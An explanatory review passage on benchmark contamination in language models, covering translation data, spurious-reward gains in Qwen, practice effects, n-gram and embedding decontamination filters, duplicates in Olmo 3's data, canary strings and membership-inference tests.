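Like tipping Pasteur's flask, putting the translations back tested the cause directly. It showed that the models' ability to translate depended on the translations, and not on something else the filter had removed with them. Models trained without bilingual documents often repeated the English when asked to translate it into German. When they did translate, they lost detail, for example by turning "kids" into "Familie" (family).

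Other abilities depended much less on bilingual text. Jiandong Shao and colleagues gave the models a passage in one language and a question about it in another. Without bilingual documents in the training data, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 30.4 to 27.5 percent on one test and rose from 21.7 to 23.2 percent on another. Scores on tests of reasoning and understanding also barely changed, but this is weak evidence because models this small were close to guessing on some of them. For example, on a yes-or-no test of whether two English sentences mean the same thing, the models scored 54.5 percent with bilingual documents and 54.9 percent without.

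The models' internal activity provides better evidence. The team took 3,000 sentences with known translations and compared the patterns of activity each one produced in a middle layer, one of the stages through which a model processes text. A sentence's closest match was its correct translation 93.7 percent of the time in models trained with bilingual documents and 92.5 percent in models trained without them. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7 percent with bilingual documents to 55.1 percent without them. Leaked translations don't explain why models whose training data hardly ever put two languages side by side still represented equivalent sentences in similar ways.

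In these small models, translations in the data account for more than half of the translation score but little of the ability to understand across languages. The translation score does not appear to come from leaked answers, since neither team reported finding the test sentences in the data. The documents contained examples of translation, and a model that learns from them to translate new sentences has generalized. Observers were wrong only in thinking that the model had learned to translate without examples.

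### Random rewards and the Qwen models

A stranger result appeared in mathematics in 2025. Developers often improve a model's mathematics through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the better-rewarded answers more probable. In a common version of the method, the weight of answer i in training is

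A_i = (r_i − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

where r_i is the answer's reward. If a coin toss decides each reward, A_i averages zero for right and wrong answers alike, and the model should learn no mathematics.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, with either correct or false rewards. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style math problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewards given only for matching a chosen wrong answer by 24.1. The same false rewards mostly failed to improve Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models.

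Rulin Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to Qwen's tendency to write its solutions as Python code, although it couldn't run the code. Answers written as code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. The share of answers written as code rose from 65 percent to around 90 percent or more under every false reward.

With 65 percent of answers in code, the expected score is 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4, which matches the model's starting score. If every answer were in code and the accuracy of each kind of answer stayed the same, the score would rise by 11.5 points to 60.9. By this rough calculation, answering in code more often could explain at most a little over half of the 21.4 points that random rewards added.

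Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test. They gave models the first 60 percent of each question and counted how often a model completed the rest word for word. These are the results for the Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exact completions | Llama3.1-8B, exact completions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
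| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Given the same partial questions, Qwen also answered 53.6 percent of MATH-500 correctly, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. Llama's low scores show that the missing text was not easy to guess. Qwen's failure on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, shows that it had no general ability to guess how mathematics questions end. The MATH-500 result is hard to explain unless the questions, and often their solutions, were in Qwen's training data.

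That still didn't show that random rewards worked by bringing out memorized answers. Wu and colleagues therefore built a clean benchmark, RandomCalculation. A program strings together random whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes into arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps. Since the program wrote them after Qwen's release, the model could not have memorized them. The answers often have many decimal places, and an all-or-nothing reward would almost never have been positive. The team therefore gave partial credit for near misses:

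r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where a is the model's answer, b the correct one, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They trained Qwen on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards it improved steadily, and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards its progress was unstable. Small gains appeared on five-step problems and faded on ten-step ones. When the team reversed the rewards, performance collapsed.

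Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. But besides being free of leaked problems, RandomCalculation tests long arithmetic rather than competition problems, and a behavior that helps with one may not help with the other. Spallanzani's experiment had a similar problem, because sealing the flask kept out fresh air as well as germs.

The American AIME competition is a closer match because it sets new problems of the same kind every year. On the 2024 problems, random rewards and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen's score. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training cutoff, the effect of the various false and weak rewards ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. This is only modest evidence of contamination, because each set has 30 problems and a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

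Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored much lower on MATH-500 when they put the questions in its official chat format. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model back to the score it could already reach without that format.

### What happened inside Qwen

In a January 2026 follow-up, *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues looked for the memorized answers inside the model. They repeated the partial-question test on more models and found no sign of memorization in Llama or OLMo, while the newer Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern as Qwen2.5. They also tracked perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and is lower for text the model predicts well. As Qwen trained on wrong rewards, its perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the questions and answers taken together. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. This is what one would expect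 if wrong rewards damage a model's general grasp of language but make stored answers easier to retrieve.

Yan and colleagues then undid the training in three of Qwen's middle layers by restoring their earlier weights. Accuracy on the MATH-500 questions they considered leaked fell from 98 to 86 percent. Accuracy hardly changed on LiveMathBench or on questions the model could solve without the false rewards.

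The way they picked the leaked questions weakens this result. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, which comes close to assuming what they wanted to show. Yet in the layer test, the model scored 78 percent on these questions even before the training, so chance or formatting probably put some of them in the group. They also treated MinervaMath as contaminated because scores on it changed so much, although Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen could complete almost none of its questions.

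Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much memorization mattered. They took 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had gone from getting wrong to getting right. A detector flagged 79 of them as seeming to rely on stored answers, but flagged none of the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. When the team halved the activity of the units they suspected of retrieving stored answers, the model failed 19 of the 128 again. The number that depended on memorization is probably higher than 19, because the team only weakened the units, but 19 is still far fewer than 128.

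Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that contamination can't fully explain gains from random rewards. They found such gains in QwQ-32B and in a Llama model that its developer had trained on the outputs of a stronger model. In one run, the Llama model's score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 training steps. A smaller Qwen model, which may also have been trained on the test, did not improve in the same way. These results show that contamination alone isn't enough to produce the gains, but not whether the gains can occur without it, because QwQ belongs to the Qwen family, and Chen and colleagues report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the original Llama and the stronger model.

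It is also unclear how random rewards could strengthen anything. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* proposes that the cause is clipping, a limit that stops one update from changing a token's probability by more than, say, 20 percent of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach that limit only at 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never stops it from rising, while a token at 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6. Random rewards could therefore favour whatever the model was already likely to write, such as Python code or a memorized answer. But Chen and colleagues found that the limit affected at most 0.2 percent of Qwen's tokens, and that switching it off often improved the results.

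They suggest instead that strong models gain because most of their answers are already right, so random rewards do less damage. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are right. In their model, the right answers lose an average of n(G − n)/G in credit when rewards are random. That is all the credit accurate rewards would have given them, so on average they get none. The calculation explains why training is steadier for strong models, since the size of the random swings also depends on n, but not why their accuracy rises.

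*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, limits and models. That seems right for the mechanism behind the MATH-500 gains. It is clearer that the gains are not evidence of new mathematical ability, because Qwen had memorized much of the test and its gains nearly disappeared on fresh problems. Formatting and the coding habit probably account for some of the gains too.

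Qwen still showed some mathematical ability on the clean arithmetic problems, where it learned from correct rewards and went beyond its earlier best, while Llama did not. Wu and colleagues accept that Qwen is the stronger of the two models. The shared lesson for researchers is to try a new training method on several model families. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends a run with false rewards as a control. If false rewards raise the score as much as real ones do, the score doesn't measure what the real rewards taught.

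### Practice on the kind of task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much practice with a type of question distorts comparisons, using 56 models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, around when developers began to describe adding instructions and question-and-answer text to pretraining. They then fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

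Here r is the score from guessing, and C is the amount of pretraining computation. The constant c is the point where models begin to score above guessing, and α is how fast they improve after it. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. θ was 7 percentage points on the multiple-choice test MMLU and 19 points on the school mathematics test GSM8K.

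The team then trained every model on the same data before each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero.

Equal scores after equal practice don't prove that practice caused the original gap, because the extra training might have taught the older models something that the newer ones had learned in another way. The team therefore tried to recreate the gap by giving practice to some copies of the older models and not to others. The practiced copies gained advantages of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the original gaps. Giving all the copies further practice removed the difference again.

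The team also had a way to tell practice from leaked answers. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, usually don't show the model a list of options. The evaluator checks which possible answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no real advantage when scored this way. When the team rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with four lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU itself, removing the list of options cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. A model that had memorized the facts in the answers should have done well in either format, so the newer models' lead came mostly from skill with lettered options.

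Practice also changed the amount of computation at which abilities seemed to emerge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models on MMLU at several stages of the extra training. They recorded the computation at which models began to beat guessing, and how well a straight line fitted a plot of accuracy against the logarithm of computation, with 1 being a perfect fit.

| Practice questions | Pretraining computation at which models beat guessing (operations) | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
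|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

After practicing on 64,000 questions, models started to beat guessing with about 23 times less computation than before. An ability that had seemed to need 6.9 billion parameters now appeared in a model with 410 million. The jump on MMLU shifted when the team changed only the amount of practice. It remained when they used a score based on the probabilities the models gave each option, so all-or-nothing scoring, to which Schaeffer and colleagues had traced many sudden jumps, was not the cause.

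One abstract of the paper states that emergence would "largely vanish" after this adjustment. The full paper more cautiously says that it disappears gradually, which fits the numbers better, since even after 64,000 questions models below a certain point still only guessed.

Practice weakens a claim of real ability more on some tests than on others. Multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks are unlikely to have taught the models most of the facts that MMLU tests. The models must have learned those in pretraining, and their earlier scores were too low because they couldn't handle the format. For GSM8K, the models practised on 600,000 worked mathematics problems, which can teach the methods that it tests. On both benchmarks, models with more pretraining still scored higher after all the models had practised, so the benefit of scale was real.

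Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. A model's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another until the models were given the extra practice. The rankings then largely agreed, and a single number for each model was almost enough to predict its relative standing on all 24. This is evidence against the idea that scores come mostly from leaked answers, since leaks would help different models on different tests.

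## Searching and filtering the training data

Researchers found the translations in PaLM's training data after the model was finished. Developers also search their data before training and delete the test questions they find. Most of their filters compare wording, so they catch copies of a question but usually miss reworded versions.

### Matching runs of words

The standard filter looks for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that appear in both a test item and a training document. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. In the model releases that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, n ranged from 10 to 20, and every method that developers named compared only wording.

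*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a filter that splits each test item into a question, an answer and any passage that goes with them. The filter cuts the text into short runs, eight tokens long for questions, and stores them in an index. It then searches the training documents for these runs. When it finds one, it extends the match token by token and scores the overlap. Rare runs add more to the score, and short items need a closer match than long ones. If the score reaches 0.85, the filter deletes the whole document.

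The K2-Horizon team reports deleting 88,625 documents in this way. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 85 percent of the matches. The team scanned for 208 benchmarks but deleted matches only for the 18 on which it reports results, so the filter does not help anyone who later tests the models on the others.

Such a filter can miss a copy in which one word has changed. Suppose a test includes this question: "A baker sells 14 loaves on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many loaves does she sell in total?" The question has 21 words, which make 9 runs of 13 words or 14 runs of 8. A web page with an exact copy shares all of these runs. If the page has "Wednesday" instead of "Tuesday", it shares none of the 13-word runs, because they all contain that word, but it still shares 6 of the 8-word runs.

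Now suppose the page reads, "Monday's customers bought 14 loaves from a bakery, and Tuesday's bought double that number. What was the two-day total?" The longest run of words it shares with the test question is "14 loaves". A French translation would share only the number. The answer is 42 in every version, so a model could learn it from any of them.

Searching for shorter runs of matching words catches more rewordings but also flags more documents that do not contain test items. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a paper on synthetic textbooks, counts a document as contaminated if it shares one 13-word run with a test item. A document can share even a run that long without containing the question, so the paper treats its count as an upper limit on copied items. The count does not cover paraphrases.

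Some filters fail because of ordinary programming mistakes. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the filter that the Allen Institute for AI built for its open models and that the K2-Horizon team later adapted. The first version missed copies of SQuAD v2, a reading test, because of an error in preparing the text. It also mishandled a test that attaches short questions to long passages. The Olmo team fixed both problems by comparing questions, answers and passages separately.

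In specialized fields, developers can also filter by the source of the benchmark tasks. *MiST* (2026), which describes training models for cybersecurity, removes material containing the identifiers on which benchmark tasks are based, such as the catalogue numbers of known software flaws. This can catch an article that rewords the description of a flaw, because the article will probably keep the flaw's number.

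Two teams tested whether deleting training text that matches benchmarks changes the results of training. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) examined a method of choosing training text that had beaten random choice by 4.13 percentage points. The team deleted every row that shared a 13-word run with any of 12 benchmarks, 0.13 percent of the total, and trained again. The method still beat random choice by 3.40 points. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) found no consistent difference between training on filtered and unfiltered documents. Because both teams filtered by wording, we can't tell from their results whether the leaked text had little effect or the filters left in most of the text that helped.

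### Searching by meaning

To find rewordings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. If each text's vector had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

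A high similarity score often means only that two texts are about the same subject. In Olmo 3's training data, Spiesberger and colleagues found almost no semantic duplicates below a similarity of 0.35, but even above 0.8, between 15 and 40 percent of the pairs were not duplicates. A person or a language model therefore has to judge the closest pairs. Judging every pair would be impossible, because the study's 468 contest problems and about 350 million training texts make about 164 billion pairs.

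*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) proposed using a language model to detect reworded test items in training data. For each test item, an embedding search finds the most similar training texts, and a strong model such as GPT-4 checks whether each one is a rewording.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar method, which NVIDIA used on the data for the later stages of training its Nemotron 3.5 models. A program shortlists pairs of training samples and benchmark questions using both shared n-grams and embeddings. A language model then labels each pair as a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer, a leaked method or harmless. NVIDIA removed 20,671 training samples (0.09 percent of the total), but these matched 6 percent of the questions in the 30 benchmarks it checked.

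NVIDIA also ran a positive control. It altered questions from two benchmarks to make more than 10,000 variants, including paraphrases and translations, and mixed them with a similar number of harmless texts on the same subjects. The judge caught 87.5 percent of the variants of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, and 79.1 percent of those of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It wrongly flagged one harmless text. But NVIDIA made all the variants from the test questions, so the control does not measure how often the judge misses an independently written problem with the same solution.

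### What a search of Olmo 3's data found

Spiesberger and colleagues chose Olmo 3 because its training data is public. They embedded a random 1 percent of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and searched it for items from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (programming-contest problems), ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and MuSR (murder mysteries to solve). They found nothing like the MuSR mysteries.

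Olmo's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles, with solutions. The latest version of the paper, which revises several earlier figures, puts the share at 49.5 percent or more of the 1,000 puzzles. An earlier version gave 70 percent, which is true only of the larger puzzles. Matching by wording can catch exact copies, so the fault was probably in how the Olmo team applied its filter. The team has since fixed the error.

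The copies may not have helped much. Olmo 3 scored 18 percent on ZebraLogic after its first stage of post-training and 28.4 percent after the next, whose data contained no copies. Reinforcement learning, whose data did contain copies, raised the score to 32.9 percent. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused this 4.5-point rise, but they did not repeat the stage without the copies, and practice on other problems could also have helped. The model still failed two-thirds of the test, even though about half of the test had been in its training data. Reinforcement learning normally uses the solution only to decide the reward, so the model never reads it, which may explain why the copies didn't help more.

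For the two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces, Spiesberger and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check up to 100 close matches per problem from each of five datasets for semantic duplicates. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs that Flash had flagged. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9 percent of the CodeForces problems.

If a problem counts as duplicated whenever the judge accepts at least one candidate text, even a low error rate per pair can inflate the count. On hand-labelled pairs, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 4.5 percent of the unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates. If its errors were independent, a problem with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 99 percent chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰). The second check should have caught many of these errors. The evidence for duplication in MBPP is also stronger than this count alone,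 because the single closest text was already a duplicate for about 90 percent of its problems.

For CodeForces, that share was only 28.4 percent, so the total of 75.9 percent depends more on the judge. But the judge missed 30.4 percent of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. Since the search also left out 99 percent of the pretraining data, the true total could well be higher.

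Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed. These are the shares of duplicate pairs that each filter removed:

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (runs of 13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4 (strings of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

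The table may understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered part of the data and removed copies that the other filters would also have caught. But just as hours of boiling failed to kill the spores in Tyndall's hay infusions, stricter word matching would not catch the remaining duplicates, because two versions of a problem may share no long run of words.

### Training on the duplicates

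To measure how much duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, which means they trained the finished model a little further. They used exact copies or reworked versions of half of a benchmark's items, with step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves and on a second benchmark from a related field. The table gives accuracy in percent:

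| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 (True Detective) |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | New stories, same solution | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 (ARC-Challenge) |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 (HumanEval) |
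| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Reworked versions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

MuSR is the clearest case of what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization, because the unseen half of the benchmark improved as much as the seen half, but the gains did not extend to True Detective. The equal improvement means the model had learned how to solve this kind of mystery, probably in part from Claude's solutions, rather than simply memorizing answers. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the solutions instead, accuracy rose to only about 82 percent. The gains on MuSR resemble the effect of practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured on MMLU and GSM8K.

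There is less evidence that the gains are limited to the benchmark itself. Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on True Detective, where guessing gives about 24, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval is the closest match of the three because it tests programming, as MBPP does, and the score on it rose by almost 12 points after training on reworked versions. So the gains on MBPP carried over to a related benchmark, but whether the gains on MuSR and ZebraLogic do is still an open question. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their related benchmarks were imperfect. They recommend that anyone who reports a benchmark score also report one from a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

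They also tested a level of duplication closer to that in real training. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. To test duplicates at the same rate, they took 10,000 ordinary training examples, replaced 500 with four reworked versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries, and trained three models on the result. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries than models trained only on ordinary examples. For Olmo 3, the difference appeared late and came partly from a fall in the comparison model's score.

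The experiment's share of benchmark-like examples is realistic only for some benchmarks. Simple Python exercises are among the most common material in any collection of code, but Olmo 3's post-training data contained no murder mysteries like MuSR's. In the experiment, one training example in twenty was such a mystery. Ordinary training data would probably raise scores much less on a benchmark about an unusual subject.

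### When a similar problem counts as a leak

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training problem as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. A natural objection is that models are supposed to learn from similar problems in training, and this definition would count many of the problems in a good programming textbook as duplicates.

In a sample of the duplicates, 63 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 43 percent of the MBPP pairs stated different problems that the same algorithm solves. Few of the duplicates were copies or close paraphrases. One MBPP exercise, for example, asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a string of binary digits. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, a method for the second problem also solves the first, but noticing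 this takes some skill.

Spiesberger and colleagues reply that being on the same topic is not enough to raise scores. When they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the closest training texts that were not duplicates, its MuSR score hardly changed, its MBPP score rose by an insignificant 2.4 points, and its ZebraLogic score fell. The MuSR result is weak support, however, because even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, which means they were hardly similar problems.

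The objection is convincing for MBPP, whose exercises are meant to test elementary programming, such as computing the volume of a sphere. A model can't learn to program without seeing such tasks, and the gain on HumanEval suggests that it learned something of wider use. The objection is weaker for CodeForces, where contestants are supposed to work out which algorithm will solve an unfamiliar problem. If the training data contains a problem with the same algorithm, the model only has to recognize the similarity. This is a real skill that human contestants also practise, but a high score earned this way is poor evidence that the model could solve a problem whose algorithm nobody has published.

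### When the training data is secret

Most outsiders cannot run these searches because developers rarely release their training data. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the leading models of 30 developers as of September 2024. All 30 had published results on public tests, but only nine had provided enough information for readers to judge how much of a test was in the training data. Four had released the data, and five had published an analysis or described how they filtered the data. Zhang and colleagues wrote to the other developers and obtained information about three more models.

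Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can search the public web or an open collection such as Olmo's for a test question. A match shows only that the developer could have picked up the question. Outsiders can also probe a finished model for memorized text, look for canary strings or write new questions. Zhang and colleagues value these methods as checks on what a developer reports, but not as substitutes for it. A developer could, for example, fine-tune a model not to reveal its training data.

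Zhang and colleagues propose that developers who publish a score on a public test should also release either the training data or a measure of its overlap with that test. They compare this to the confidence intervals that statisticians are expected to give with their results. Developers would choose how to measure the overlap. Zhang and colleagues did not grade those methods in their survey, but they call them "inconsistent, opaque, and often not comprehensive".

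How many leaked items a search finds depends heavily on the method. For each benchmark, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports how many items share a 13-word run with the training text, and the highest percentage of any one item's 8-word runs found there. For Chartography, the figures are 0 items and 3.7 percent. This is good evidence that the text contains no copies of the items, but both figures could be just as low if it contained thorough paraphrases or translations. In Olmo 3's data, matching 13-word runs caught only one in a thousand of the MBPP duplicates.

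A report would be more useful if it also included a search by meaning and, as NVIDIA's did, the share of planted rewordings the search missed. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest the field needs a small, open model for finding duplicates. They trained two early versions, which found 89 percent of the MBPP duplicates and 84 percent of the CodeForces duplicates in a test set labelled by a larger model. Embedding their sample took two days on eight high-end chips. At that rate, the full corpus would take roughly 1,600 chip-days, which a large developer could afford.

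Spiesberger and colleagues could find the ZebraLogic copies only because the Olmo team publishes its training data, and the researchers warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated. If only a few developers report overlap, their models will look worse than competitors' models, whose training data may contain just as much test material.

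## Canary strings and tests for memorized text

Anyone who can use a model can test it for traces of a benchmark, even when the training data is secret. Some tests look for a marker that the benchmark's makers planted in its files. Others check whether the model predicts the benchmark's text better than it should, or try to make it recite the answers. A clear positive result can prove that the model was trained on some of the test items, while a negative result proves much less. Neither shows how many points the leak added to the score.

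### The marker in BIG-bench's files

Every task in the BIG-bench collection contains a canary string. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes a canary string as a unique sequence of characters that people can later use to check whether a model's training data included the document around it. BIG-bench's string is a GUID, a standard identifier with 32 hexadecimal digits. There are more than 10³⁶ possible GUIDs, so nobody will write the same one by accident.

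A developer can use a program to discard every document that contains the string. The program needs no list of test questions. It can also remove translations and discussions of the questions, which matching by wording would miss, but only if the people who wrote those texts included the string. The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that BIG-bench's makers wanted discussions of the benchmark to include the string as well. Many later benchmarks built their own canaries around BIG-bench's so that a filter for the original would catch those benchmarks too.

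The filter fails if a developer doesn't run it or if a copy of the test lacks the canary string. Someone who pastes one question into a forum, for example, probably won't include the string.

Outsiders can use the same string to test a finished model. If the model writes out the whole canary without searching the web, its training data almost certainly contained it, because the chance of guessing the string is negligible.

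### Ranking the canary against random strings

A model that can't recite a canary may still give it a higher probability than it gives other random strings. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced a measure of this, called exposure, in *The Secret Sharer*. They were worried that models might leak private data, such as a credit card number from people's email. They planted random strings in training data and measured each one's log-perplexity in the trained model.

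Log-perplexity is the training loss calculated with logarithms to base 2, so the result is in bits. A lower value means the model found the string more probable. A canary's rank is its place when all the strings that could have been drawn are sorted from lowest to highest log-perplexity. If there are R possible strings,

exposure = log₂ R − log₂ rank

There are too many possible GUIDs to rank them all, but a random sample is enough to estimate the canary's exposure. Suppose an evaluator generates 1,023 random strings in the canary's format, and the model gives the canary a lower log-perplexity than any of them. If the canary was never in the training data, it is just another random string, equally likely to take any of the 1,024 ranks, so its chance of coming first is 1/1,024, or just under 0.001. The estimated exposure is log₂ 1,024 − log₂ 1 = 10 bits. If the canary came eighth, the chance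 of ranking at least that high would be 8/1,024, or 1/128, and the estimated exposure would be 7 bits.

A sample of this size can measure at most ten bits, however well the model knows the canary. Each additional bit requires twice as many strings. The evaluator should also count how many models they test. If 100 models never saw the canary, there is still about a 9 percent chance that it ranks first in at least one of them.

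The ranking can detect memorization that a simple request would miss. Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. Of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, the model gave the planted one the lowest log-perplexity, an exposure of about 30 bits. Yet the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a model that always wrote the most probable next digit would have gotten the first digit wrong. But the ranking requires the probabilities a model gives to text chosen by the tester, which many commercial services don't provide.

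### Models that know the canary

The clearest case comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which states in a footnote that parts of BIG-bench had inadvertently entered GPT-4's training data and that OpenAI therefore left the benchmark out of its results. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a later report by outside testers that GPT-4-base, the version before the later stages of training, could reproduce the canary. The model also recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 tasks tested, including one on simple arithmetic.

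The recalled code is good evidence that those tasks were in GPT-4's training data, but the leak could not have raised a published BIG-bench score, because OpenAI never published one for GPT-4. The blog therefore goes too far when it adds that readers now know why language models do so well on their benchmarks.

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists four other models that could reproduce the string: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The post calls the Claude case mysterious because Anthropic's public statements strongly imply that the company filters on canaries.

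Google's case led to an argument about what it proves when a model can reproduce a canary string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro reliably reproduced the canary string and infers that Google probably trained it on a broad set of benchmark data. According to the follow-up post, Dave Orr confirmed that Google chooses not to filter on canaries and uses other methods. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini added that Google removes text containing benchmark questions whether or not the canary is present, and considered this the stronger filter.

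If Google's filter works as described, Gemini could have learned the canary from pages that contained no test questions. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a review of the model, notes that the string can appear in other posts. People quote it when they write about evaluation, and some of those pages are now about models that can recite it. We therefore need separate evidence, such as the code that GPT-4 recalled, to tell whether a model that knows the canary also saw test items.

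Google's approach still has a weakness, because filters that match wording miss nearly all reworded test items, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with Olmo 3's data. A blog post that paraphrases a benchmark problem and works through the solution might get past such a filter, but a search for the canary would catch it if the author had included the string. The two filters catch different documents, and even the commenter who defended Google's choice would have preferred both.

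A model that can't reproduce the canary may still have been trained on the test. The copies in its training data may have lost the string, or the developer may have removed every file with the canary but left in the copies without it. The string may also have appeared too rarely for the model to memorize it. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for suggesting how to finish sentences in emails. Canaries that made up about one in a billion of the training sequences left no sign of memorization. One that they inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10 bits. The model was about a thousand times more likely to produce it than another random phrase, but still very unlikely to produce either.

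### Min-K% and texts from different years

Many test items have no canary attached. For these, researchers have tried membership inference, which means estimating from a model's outputs or probabilities whether a given text was in its training data. A widely used method, Min-K%, looks only at the tokens that the model found least probable:

Min-K% score = (1/n) × Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over the n least probable tokens

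K is the percentage of tokens included in the score, starting with the least probable. Any fluent text contains many easily predicted tokens, so these are weak evidence that the model has seen the text. An unfamiliar text usually also contains a few tokens to which the model assigns low probability. If a text has ten tokens and K is 20, only the two least probable tokens count. If the model gave them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, the score is (−6.9 − 4.6)/2, or about −5.8. If it had seen the text and gave them 0.05 and 0.1, the score is about −2.6. The evaluator classifies texts that score above some threshold as seen.

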